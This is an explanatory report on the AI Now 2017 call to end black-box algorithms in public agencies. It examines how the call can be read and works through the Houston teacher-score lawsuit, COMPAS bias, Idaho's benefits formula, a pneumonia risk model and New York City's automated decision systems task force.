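# The AI Now 2017 Report's call to end black-box AI in core public agencies

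## What the 2017 report asked public agencies to stop using

The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) makes ten recommendations, the first of which is that core public agencies stop using black-box AI. It concerns automated decision systems, which are software that makes, or helps officials make, decisions about people, such as whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or how a school district rates a teacher. Such a system is a black box when outsiders cannot examine how it works or how well it performs. This can be because it is secret, untested or too complex for anyone to follow.

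The AI Now Institute, which published the report, is a research centre at New York University that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Its founders, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google Open Research, had chaired a first symposium on the subject with the Obama White House in July 2016. They wrote the 2017 report with Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo, both of New York University. Andrew Selbst, of Yale's Information Society Project and the research institute Data & Society, and Solon Barocas of Cornell University edited it. The AI Now Institute (2017) announced the report in a press release on 18 October 2017, credited the MacArthur Foundation with supporting it, and said the institute would officially launch in November.

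Most of the report reviews the previous year's research on labour, bias, civil rights and the ethics of AI. Only the first of its ten recommendations is for public agencies; the other nine are mainly for companies and researchers. The AI Now Institute's accompanying essay, *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, offers three cases as warnings: a lawsuit by Houston teachers, the COMPAS score for criminal defendants and a hospital's pneumonia model. It also notes that New York City was already considering a bill on the subject.

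### The wording

Campolo and colleagues address the recommendation to "core public agencies" and give those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education as "high stakes" examples. They introduce the four with "such as", so the recommendation could also cover a tax office or an immigration service, though they name neither. They do not define "core" or specify a level of government.

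The AI Now 2017 Report asked core public agencies to give up black-box AI, including "the unreviewed or unvalidated use" of three kinds of system: pre-trained models, systems licensed from outside vendors, and algorithmic processes created in-house. A pre-trained model has already been trained, often on data the agency did not choose, before the agency uses it for its own purpose. Licensed systems come with a contract, and sometimes with a claim that the design is a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that the law protects while its owner keeps it confidential. In-house processes need not raise either difficulty, so their inclusion means that the report objected to more than outsourcing.

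Validation tests whether a system's outputs are accurate for the people and purpose it serves, so a model that predicts well in one state may still be unvalidated in another. "Unreviewed" and "unvalidated" describe the use of a system, not the system itself, so an agency could keep a model once someone had reviewed and validated it. But the recommendation is worded as one that "includes" such use, which leaves open whether it also rules out some black boxes even after review.

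The report bases this recommendation on due process, the US constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedure before taking away a person's liberty, property or protected benefit. The recommendation mentions "serious due process concerns" without setting out the argument, but the body of the report supplies parts of it. It cites Rebecca Wexler, who had documented courts adopting trade secret doctrine in ways that kept criminal defendants from asserting their rights at trial. It also cites Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wanted safeguards at every stage of a system's life, from data collection to public audits of scores with critical effects on people. (An audit is an examination of a system's code, data or outputs by someone other than its maker or user.) Underlying both is the idea that a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing its basis. Due process binds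 governments but not private companies, which helps explain why the recommendation covers only public agencies.

Under the final clause, agencies should "at a minimum" make the systems "available" for the public to audit, test and review, and hold them to standards of accountability. The report does not describe those standards. Its seventh recommendation is that the field create strong standards for auditing, which suggests that agencies had little to adopt in October 2017.

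### A ban, a pause or a minimum standard

The recommendation's last clause sets terms, including public auditing, on which agencies might keep using black boxes, which is in tension with the call to stop using them. AI Now published three versions of the call on the same day, each of a different strength, and an agency would have had to do quite different things to comply with each.

Read literally, "should no longer use" is a ban. The AI Now Institute's press release used stronger wording, saying that institutions should "immediately cease" using such systems, but the recommendation itself doesn't include "immediately". Under a ban, an agency would have to list its software, switch off whatever counted as a black box, and return to its earlier practice, which in many cases would be the unaided judgement of officials. Such a rule is hard to evade, because an agency can't keep a system running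 by promising to test it next year. It also has a drawback. Campolo and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems at their best can reduce people's conscious and unconscious biases, and they cited a study by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and their co-authors in which a predictive algorithm could help judges hold fewer defendants in jail before trial. A ban that gave systems no way to qualify for use again would forgo such gains wherever the better predictor was opaque.

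In the press release, Whittaker described a pause, saying institutions should stop "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness". The AI Now Institute's accompanying essay compared AI with new drugs, which must pass trials before they reach the market and are monitored afterwards. The length of the pause would depend on when the methods arrived. By the institute's own account, the industry had no standardised way to test and audit AI systems, and nobody had an established way to measure their effects in a particular social setting. Hardly any system then in use could have qualified, so for some time the pause would have worked much like a ban. AI Now also named no one to decide when the evidence for an algorithm is good enough, as a regulator does for drugs.

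The report's minimum standard is less strict than its call to end black-box AI. An agency may keep a system as long as outsiders can audit, test and review it. Complying would then mostly involve contracts and record-keeping, because the agency could keep only vendors that permit inspection. The word "available" weakens the standard, since a system can be available for testing even if nobody has tested it. The clause also does not specify what should happen to a system that fails.

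The recommendation is most coherent if a system stops being a black box, and so is no longer banned, once outsiders have reviewed and validated it. This is probably the intended meaning, since the institute's press release asked agencies to move toward systems that deliver accountability through "validation, auditing, or public review". This reading works well enough for systems that are secret or untested, but less well for complex ones, because researchers can test a large neural network for years and still be unable to explain why it scored one applicant above another.

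### What makes a system opaque

The recommendation does not define "black box", so its reach depends on which obstacles count. In *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: intentional secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of people who cannot read code, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. Campolo and colleagues cite her paper on the difficulty, "sometimes even technical impossibility", of understanding exactly how an AI system reached a decision. They also mention secrecy when discussing proprietary systems. Their word "unvalidated" adds a fourth obstacle, since a scoring rule can be public, short and readable by anyone while nobody knows whether it is accurate.

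The term "black box" is still used loosely. The 2020 briefing *Interpretable machine learning* uses it both for systems that are too complex to understand fully and for systems whose workings are deliberately concealed, for instance because the technology is proprietary.

Each problem needs a different remedy, and fixing one leaves the others in place. A government can end secrecy by requiring disclosure as a condition of purchase. If evidence is missing, an agency can run a validation study without publishing the code. If a system is too complex, the agency can choose an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output, or settle for a partial explanation after the fact. Technical illiteracy is mostly an obstacle to "public review". Publishing source code does little for a benefits claimant who cannot read it, so someone with the skill has to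 review it on the claimant's behalf.

The recommendation also covers a wide range of technologies. In a footnote, Campolo and colleagues define AI broadly, from early rule-based systems, in which people write the instructions by hand, to deep neural networks. The recommendation applies to "algorithmic systems" as well as "AI", so it includes a points table used in a probation office.

A hypothetical county illustrates how much the three versions of the call differ. Its court scores defendants with a published ten-question checklist, one point for each "yes", but nobody has compared the scores with what the defendants later did. Its welfare office picks claims for fraud checks with a vendor's formula, a weighted sum of four facts about each household. The vendor has tested the formula but keeps the weights and test results secret, even from the county. Its hospital reads chest scans with a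 neural network that no one can follow step by step, but outside researchers may test it on their own cases and publish the error rates, and several have.

| Imagined system | Ban | Pause | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published checklist, never validated | Forbidden | Forbidden until somebody validates it | Allowed |
| Secret but simple formula | Forbidden | Forbidden until outsiders can check it | Forbidden |
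| Neural network open to outside tests | Forbidden if complexity alone makes a black box | Forbidden until accepted test methods exist and it passes | Allowed |

The checklist is the most transparent of the three, but the ban still covers it because the AI Now 2017 Report expressly includes unvalidated use. Under a pause, the court could in principle get it back soon, since comparing scores with outcomes is ordinary statistics. In practice that comparison is awkward, because only the defendants whom a judge releases have the chance to reoffend, so the outcomes cover just part of the people scored. Campolo and colleagues make this point about risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as being rearrested. The minimum standard would let the court keep using the checklist, which anyone can inspect, even though no one has validated it.

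The welfare formula fails every version of the standard, although a clerk could work it out on paper. The vendor's private tests do not help because outsiders cannot verify them. The formula is also the easiest system to fix, since one contract amendment might be enough. Whether the neural network fails depends on whether a system that people can test but whose workings they cannot follow is still a black box, and the recommendation's wording does not settle that.

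### How others took the call

Press coverage that the AI Now Institute excerpted on its website described black boxes as systems "opaque to outside scrutiny", a phrase that fits the secret formula better than the network. In that coverage, Crawford argued that algorithmic decisions should carry due-process protections equivalent to those for human decisions. She added that agencies can sometimes disclose information about a system and its performance without disclosing its code, which is sometimes protected intellectual property. This partly answers the objection that openness would destroy trade secrets, because the vendor of the fraud formula could keep its weights secret and publish its error rates. But error rates describe a system's record over many people, and a claimant who suspects that the office entered her income wrongly needs to know what the formula did with her own file.

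Publication also requires an agency to have something to publish. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman set out to test the limits of transparency around government algorithms. According to MIPLC's *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*, a summary of a talk by Brauneis, they filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs and concluded that most governments disclose too little for anyone to evaluate accuracy and fairness. They proposed that governments create records of what they wanted from an algorithm and how they validated it, that contractors tell agencies how they developed it, and that agencies and courts treat trade secrecy as a limited exception to disclosure. AI Now's minimum standard does not include the demand for new records, so an agency that never wrote down its objectives could open every file it has and still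 leave an auditor with nothing to measure the algorithm against.

Other journalists took the recommendation as an objection to complexity. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* reported that AI Now wanted black-box algorithms phased out until people understood them better, and that it was "largely referring to deep learning". The first claim is a fair paraphrase of the pause Whittaker described. The second conflicts with AI Now's own definition of AI, and would exclude the county's checklist and fraud formula from the recommendation. Ian Sample's *Computer Says No* (2017), in the Guardian, reported that the institute had urged agencies to ban black-box AIs because nobody can explain their decisions. This describes a full ban rather than a pause, and again gives complexity as the only reason.

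The legal objection to black boxes is most disputable when it concerns complexity. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* argues that government can satisfy the law's demand for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, and that machine-learning systems will become easier to explain anyway. If that is right, due process gives no reason to withdraw the hospital's neural network merely because no one can trace its steps, and the case against black boxes rests only on secrecy and missing tests. AI Now could reply that an account of purpose and design is the same for everyone the system scores, so it would not tell one person why she lost.

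### Two British committees

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was already examining the same problem when AI Now published its report. It had opened its inquiry five weeks earlier, on 13 September 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*. Its conclusions, published on 23 May 2018 in UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*, do not mention AI Now. The committee wanted the government to publish, by default, explanations of how algorithms work whenever those algorithms affect the rights and liberties of individuals. It also wanted a public list of the algorithms with significant impacts in central government, and a minister to oversee them. It did not ask anyone to switch systems off. It recognised that companies might object to revealing how the products they had built for public services worked, and suggested exploring whether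 "data trusts", a proposed arrangement for sharing data, could release the material in a de-sensitised form. It also acknowledged that making explanations understandable is difficult in practice.

This is close to AI Now's minimum standard, but the emphasis differs. Campolo and colleagues asked that outsiders be able to test a system, whereas the committee asked mainly that government explain it well enough for a reasonable person to challenge the result. The government replied on 10 September 2018, according to UK Parliament. It planned no legally binding right to challenge algorithmic decisions, as Civil Service World reported in *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*, and would not commit to the list or the minister.

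In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British prime minister on ethics in public office, looked at AI in government and thought that fears about black boxes might be overstated. In a House of Lords debate on 12 February 2020, a speaker summarised a committee report, evidently this one, as recommending greater transparency from public bodies about their use of algorithms, guidance on equality law, a single coherent regulatory framework, a body to advise existing regulators, and proper routes of redress for citizens who feel a decision was unfair (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 12th February 2020*, 2020). A public body could follow all of these recommendations without taking any system out of service.

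## The cases behind the call: Houston's teacher scores, COMPAS and a pneumonia model

Of the three cases in the AI Now Institute's essay, the Houston lawsuit fits the recommendation best, because a public agency there relied on a formula that its vendor kept secret. COMPAS was also secret, but journalists tested it from outside. The pneumonia model wasn't secret to the researchers who built it, but they couldn't trace how it reached its predictions.

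### Houston's teacher scores

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly on "value added", a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributes to students' progress on standardised tests. It licensed a system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines the method. The software compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result of 2 or more put the teacher "well above" average and a result under −2 "well below", with three bands in between.

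If a teacher's students gained 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5, her result would be exactly −2, which is in the second-lowest band. A standard error of 1.4 would lower her result to about −2.1 and put her in the lowest band, even though her students' gains were the same.

A teacher could lose her job because of the ratings. Student performance made up half of the overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added poor value-added results to its official reasons for not renewing a contract.

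SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not audit the scores it received. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

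The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued the school district in 2014. The district asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. A magistrate judge in a federal trial court, who heard the case with both sides' consent, ruled on that request on 4 May 2017, but the ruling was not a final judgment. The judge denied the request on one claim, that teachers had no fair way to contest a dismissal based on the scores, and ruled for the district on all the others.

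The teachers had therefore won the right to take one claim to trial. The American Federation of Teachers, or AFT, nevertheless called the ruling a "huge victory", and AI Now wrote that the teachers had "successfully sued". Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020), in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, are more exact. They describe the teachers as having established a "viable" constitutional claim, after earlier federal challenges to value-added scores had failed. (Amrein-Beardsley had testified as an expert in the case.)

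AI Now also said that the case had exposed the algorithm as "deeply flawed", which goes further than the ruling did. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS* recounts the teachers' argument that the scores were inaccurate and unfair. But the judge rejected their claim that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers, and held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that there was good evidence that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness is measured by test results.

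The case never reached trial because the parties settled in October 2017, the month AI Now published its report. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* specifies that the district may not dismiss a teacher over a score as long as she cannot independently test or challenge it, so a value-added system that teachers could check would still be allowed. The settlement changed little in the short run, since the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it.

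### The due process argument

Teachers with a contract have a property interest in their jobs, so a public employer must give them a fair chance to object before it dismisses them. To decide how much procedure is enough, US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Secrecy mainly affects the risk of a mistake, because nobody outside SAS can find the error if a clerk links the wrong students to a teacher or the code has a bug.

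The Houston judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them retested, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a retest. Houston had likewise given its teachers only a general description of EVAAS and nothing they could retest.

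Legal scholars had developed this argument before the ruling. Citron and Pasquale, whom the AI Now report cites, argued in *The Scored Society* (2014) that people should be able to inspect and challenge the scores used to judge them. In *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, later a co-founder of AI Now, proposed that people affected by a prediction get notice of it, a hearing to contest it and a neutral decision-maker. Texas law already gave teachers a hearing and the right to cross-examine witnesses, but these were of little use when no district witness could explain how SAS had calculated the score.

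The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its trade secrets. The judge accepted this, but said the district still could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. The remedy was to overturn the policy and let SAS keep its secrets. AI Now's call, if read as a ban, would have much the same effect, since the agency would give up the system and the vendor would lose a customer but not its trade secrets.

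AI Now's minimum standard would have helped Houston's teachers less. A public audit could have established whether the SAS software worked as designed, but not whether one teacher's score was right. To check her score, a teacher would also need the test records of students across the state, because each score depends on everyone else's, and schools can hardly release those records.

AI Now's essay gave no example from welfare, though there was already one in Idaho. The state used its own formula to set care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When it cut their benefits, it called the formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the civil liberties group that represented them. The formula was a simple spreadsheet that added or subtracted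 dollars for each need. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows that its main fault was a lack of validation. Only 733 of the state's initial 3,512 records proved usable, and the state had never checked how many people received too little. The court held that the tool's unreliability violated due process and ordered regular testing.

The state struggled to replace the formula after the court struck it down. It settled and chose a commercial assessment, but the publisher would not let recipients see the manual, and withdrew after the court ruled against that secrecy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt because it still had no new tool. The old one remained in use, though recipients could keep their earlier budgets if those were higher. AI Now's ban would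 have met the same difficulty, since the state still needed a way to set budgets.

### COMPAS and its error rates

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to courts and other criminal justice agencies. Northpointe derived them from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the company disclosed some of the factors in its formula but kept the calculations proprietary.

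The journalists tested the scores without access to the formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people the county scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

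| ProPublica's Broward County results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among everyone scored | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and in July 2016 its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan published a full reply. They argued that the third row was the proper test, because a judge needs a given score to mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. On that measure, COMPAS's results for the two groups were about equal.

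Both sides had described the same scores correctly. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relation between the two measures:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate (first row of the table), FNR is the false negative rate (second row), PPV is the positive predictive value (third row), and p is the share of the group who were rearrested. For black defendants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 45%. Using white defendants' rearrest rate instead, with nothing else changed, lowers it to 27%. So a score that was equally reliable for both groups, and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, would still wrongly flag many more black defendants. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not remove that gap. The figures also count arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily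 for the same conduct, the rearrest rates reflect that bias.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in how the journalists assembled their data had inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The last two rows of the table are therefore probably too high. Correcting the mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

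COMPAS is an awkward example for AI Now. It was opaque because its formula was secret, yet outsiders found the disparity because they could get the scores and records of later arrests. An agency could meet much of the demand for public testing by releasing such data with names removed, even if the vendor's formula stayed secret.

Testing of this kind does little to help a defendant whose score is based on a wrong answer. Rebecca Wexler described such a case in the *New York Times* in 2017. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was denied parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found that an official had answered a question about him incorrectly, but he could not show how much the answer affected his score because the weights were secret.

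Courts have been less receptive to the due process argument about COMPAS than to the one in Houston. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The Houston judge cited that decision in a footnote. He also doubted that value-added scores were only one factor among several, because the district had said it aimed to remove most of the teachers who scored badly.

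### Are judges any more transparent?

A court that gives up COMPAS still has to decide whom to release, and judges can be hard to understand too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often cannot observe what led them to a decision, and that the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Because the law accepts a judge's stated reasons without requiring an account of what went on in the judge's brain, Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to demand a more detailed explanation from software.

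Judges may also be less accurate than an algorithm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), the bail study by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and their co-authors that AI Now's report cites, used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, following the algorithm cut such failures by about 25% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by about 42% with no more failures. The study also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

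A ban would give up these large benefits, but they are simulated. To infer what jailed defendants would have done if released, the study compared strict judges with lenient ones who saw similar cases. Judges may also ignore an algorithm's advice. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied a Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores, and found a small rise in releases that faded as judges returned to their old habits.

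Meeting AI Now's minimum standard need not mean losing these benefits. The study's algorithm was complex but not a commercial secret, and a court could use it once outsiders were able to test it.

The comparison with judges is weaker when it comes to appeals. A defendant can challenge a judge's stated reasons before a higher court, even if they aren't the whole truth, but a secret score comes with no reasons to challenge. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) compare an opaque system to a witness whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. They accept that AI may make bail and sentencing fairer, but argue that even an accurate system can be procedurally unfair.

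Their demand is narrower than AI Now's in that they do not generally require developers to publish source code. It is stricter in that they want the system's logic to be intelligible to the people it affects, as well as open to independent testing, which would exclude a neural network that nobody can follow. They answer companies that claim trade secrecy by arguing that secrecy may be acceptable for recommending films but not in the justice system, and that governments should write this into their purchasing rules. They also call for periodic audits in each jurisdiction, because a score that is unbiased in one city may be biased in another. California already requires such audits every three years for pretrial tools.

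### The pneumonia model

In its essay's one sentence on the medical case, AI Now says researchers at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center found that software "used to triage pneumonia patients" overlooked an important risk factor. But in the best-known account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) by Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and colleagues, doctors never used the worrying model on patients, and the risk factor, asthma, was in the data. The danger was that the model would rate patients with asthma as lower risk.

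In the 1990s a research project trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

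In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers could delete the rule because they could read it, but they could not tell whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, or other dangerous ones that no rule had revealed. They therefore judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

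Complexity was the problem here, and the researchers voluntarily did what AI Now would later ask public agencies to do. The minimum standard might not have caught the flaw, because outsiders who tested the network on more patients from the same hospitals would have found its predictions for asthma patients accurate.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an interpretable model, which calculates the risk of death as a sum:

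log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve for a single factor, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of factors. A doctor can look at each curve separately, see that asthma lowers the total, and correct or remove that term. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly about 86% of the time, slightly more often than a random forest, a complex method that combines many decision trees.

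Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, generalises from results like this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that people wrongly assume accuracy requires complexity, and that explanations added to a black box afterwards can misrepresent it, so it is better to use a model that needs no such explanation. Her example for criminal justice is a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicts rearrest in the Broward County data about as well as COMPAS. Her case is strongest for tables like this, in which each fact means something to a reader. Interpretable models are harder to build for chest scans, where the raw data are millions of pixels.

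The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He thinks doctors may rely on an opaque model if careful trials show it is accurate and safe, just as they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. AI Now's own comparison of AI with new drugs is consistent with his view.

How strongly the asthma rule counts against London's view depends on the kind of trial. The rule would have passed a test against old records. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed it, but only after some asthma patients had gone home without the treatment they needed. The readable models let researchers find the problem before any patient was at risk.

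## New York City's attempt to open its agencies' algorithms

AI Now could only urge public agencies to give up black-box AI, but a legislature could compel them. When AI Now released its report on 18 October 2017, New York City's council was already debating a bill to make the city's agencies publish their algorithms' source code, the instructions that programmers write. James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, had introduced the bill on 24 August, and the committee had held a hearing on it on 16 October.

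*Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), which Rashida Richardson edited for AI Now, is the fullest history of what followed. It is a "shadow report", an outside coalition's counterpart to an official one, and it is not neutral. Richardson had spoken at the October hearing for the New York Civil Liberties Union, which supported the bill, and AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force that the shadow report criticises. But the task force's own report confirms two of the shadow report's main complaints, that members never agreed on a definition and saw very few of the city's systems.

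### From source code to a task force

Vacca's bill covered agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police the city. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, each agency would have to publish its source code online and let members of the public submit data to test the algorithm and receive the results. Vacca said he could not answer constituents who asked him about the outcomes these systems produced.

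The right to run tests might have helped people more than access to the code, because someone who cannot read code could still enter the facts of her own case, change one and see whether the result changed. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner whose COMPAS form contained a wrong answer, needed a test like that, although a city bill would not have applied to the state parole board. The proposal was close to AI Now's minimum standard. It did not require agencies to validate their systems or stop using any of them, so an agency could have published a bad formula and kept using it.

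City officials told the committee that the bill might not be feasible as written. They also worried that publication would make the city's computer systems less secure, and that people who learned how an algorithm allocated services could "game" it. Vendors' secrets were another obstacle. Greyerbiehl (2019), in *Automated Decision System Task Force*, says the source-code requirement was dropped because the administration was concerned about breaching contracts with vendors. Richardson reports no objections about cost from the hearing, though the city's task force later raised the cost of archiving old systems.

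Most of the public testimony supported the bill. Noel Hidalgo, who ran the civic technology group BetaNYC, answered the point about vendors in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)* (2017), arguing that neither copyright nor trade secrets should stand in the way of accountable city government. He also wanted an annual report and a "dictionary" for each algorithm, like the one the city's open data law already required.

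The worry about gaming is reasonable for systems that rely on information people can change, such as what a family writes on a form, but weak for those that rely on fixed records, such as the family's past investigations. The security objection applies mainly to code, since a list of systems and their purposes would be of little use to an attacker.

One draft from that autumn would have avoided much of the problem. It would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system that city agencies used, with its purpose and the decisions it assisted. The city would then have had to either publish a plan for releasing technical information or explain in detail why it could not. After further negotiations the sponsors dropped the list too, and on 7 December the committee took up a version that only created a task force. The council passed it 47–0 four days later. In January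 it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature, making New York the first US jurisdiction to set up such a task force by law.

New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) gave the task force 18 months to recommend which systems needed oversight, how a person could get an explanation of a decision, and how the city could detect and remedy disproportionate harm to groups such as racial minorities or disabled people. The task force also had to suggest what the public should learn about each system and consider whether the city could archive old systems and their data. The law did not require anyone to follow the recommendations, or to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with a police investigation.

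### A task force without a definition or a list

AI Now's documented involvement began after the bill had lost its disclosure rules. In January 2018 a coalition of advocates and researchers sent de Blasio a list of suggested task force members that included Whittaker, and he appointed her in May. He also appointed Solon Barocas, who had co-edited AI Now's 2017 report. A coalition letter published by the NYCLU had advised against appointing the police department or the mayor's criminal justice office, because litigation or public criticism over their own systems could give them a conflict of interest, but both got seats. People from outside city government held 11 of the 20 seats, but the task force made recommendations only by consensus.

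The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force spent months discussing what counted as an automated decision system. Local Law 49 defined one as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use "to make or assist in making decisions". The task force observed in its report (2019) that this arguably covered internet searches and spreadsheets. A clerk who checked a spreadsheet total before making a decision might be using one. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it covered every important system. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the law was meant for and make any rules unworkable.

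Idaho's formula for care budgets was a simple spreadsheet, so a definition that left out spreadsheets would not have covered a system that a federal court held violated due process. But an office that had to review every spreadsheet New York City's agencies used would have little time for the important ones.

To get around this, Richardson's coalition proposed defining the term broadly, to cover any technology or procedure meant to support or replace officials' decisions, and then letting agencies exclude trivial cases such as short-lived Excel formulas. Agencies would still argue over borderline systems, but each would publish what it had excluded and why, and the public could challenge the exclusions.

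In April 2019, almost a year after de Blasio appointed the members, the chairs told the council that they still had no agreed definition. They published a checklist in May, and members disagreed about it at a public forum that month.

The members also lacked information about the systems themselves, though those from outside government had repeatedly asked to see examples. At the April hearing the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, who directed the mayor's Office of Operations, said that the city did not plan to list its systems for the task force or the public. The chairs admitted that the task force had not yet reviewed any of the systems. Barocas and another member, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, gave joint testimony to the council (2019) that day. Richardson summarises the outside members' argument that they could not do what the law required without this information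 and that the council should help them get it.

Some members replied that so broad a definition made it hard to pick examples, and that showing examples to the task force might raise legal, privacy or security problems. The vague definition thus became a reason not to produce examples, which left members with little to test a better definition on.

A week after the hearing, AI Now published its own chart of known systems in New York, compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart left out systems that nobody had reported, but it showed that a list could be started before everyone agreed on a definition. After working out a procedure for legal review, the task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

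A coalition letter on the Brennan Center's website urged the task force to recommend a permanent independent body that could enforce the rules against agencies. Some members also wanted the body to have enforcement powers, but others did not, and some doubted what it could lawfully do.

### The official report and the shadow report

De Blasio released the task force's report on 19 November 2019. It recommends a central office to guide agencies, starting with the "highest-priority" systems. The office would judge priority by features such as a system's complexity and its possible effect on a person's liberty or finances. Agencies would check these systems for disproportionate harm, report on them, and publish the information where the law allowed. The public could send questions through one website. The report does not assess any particular system or recommend that an agency stop using one.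 The task force acknowledged that it had sometimes chosen general recommendations over specific ones to reach consensus.

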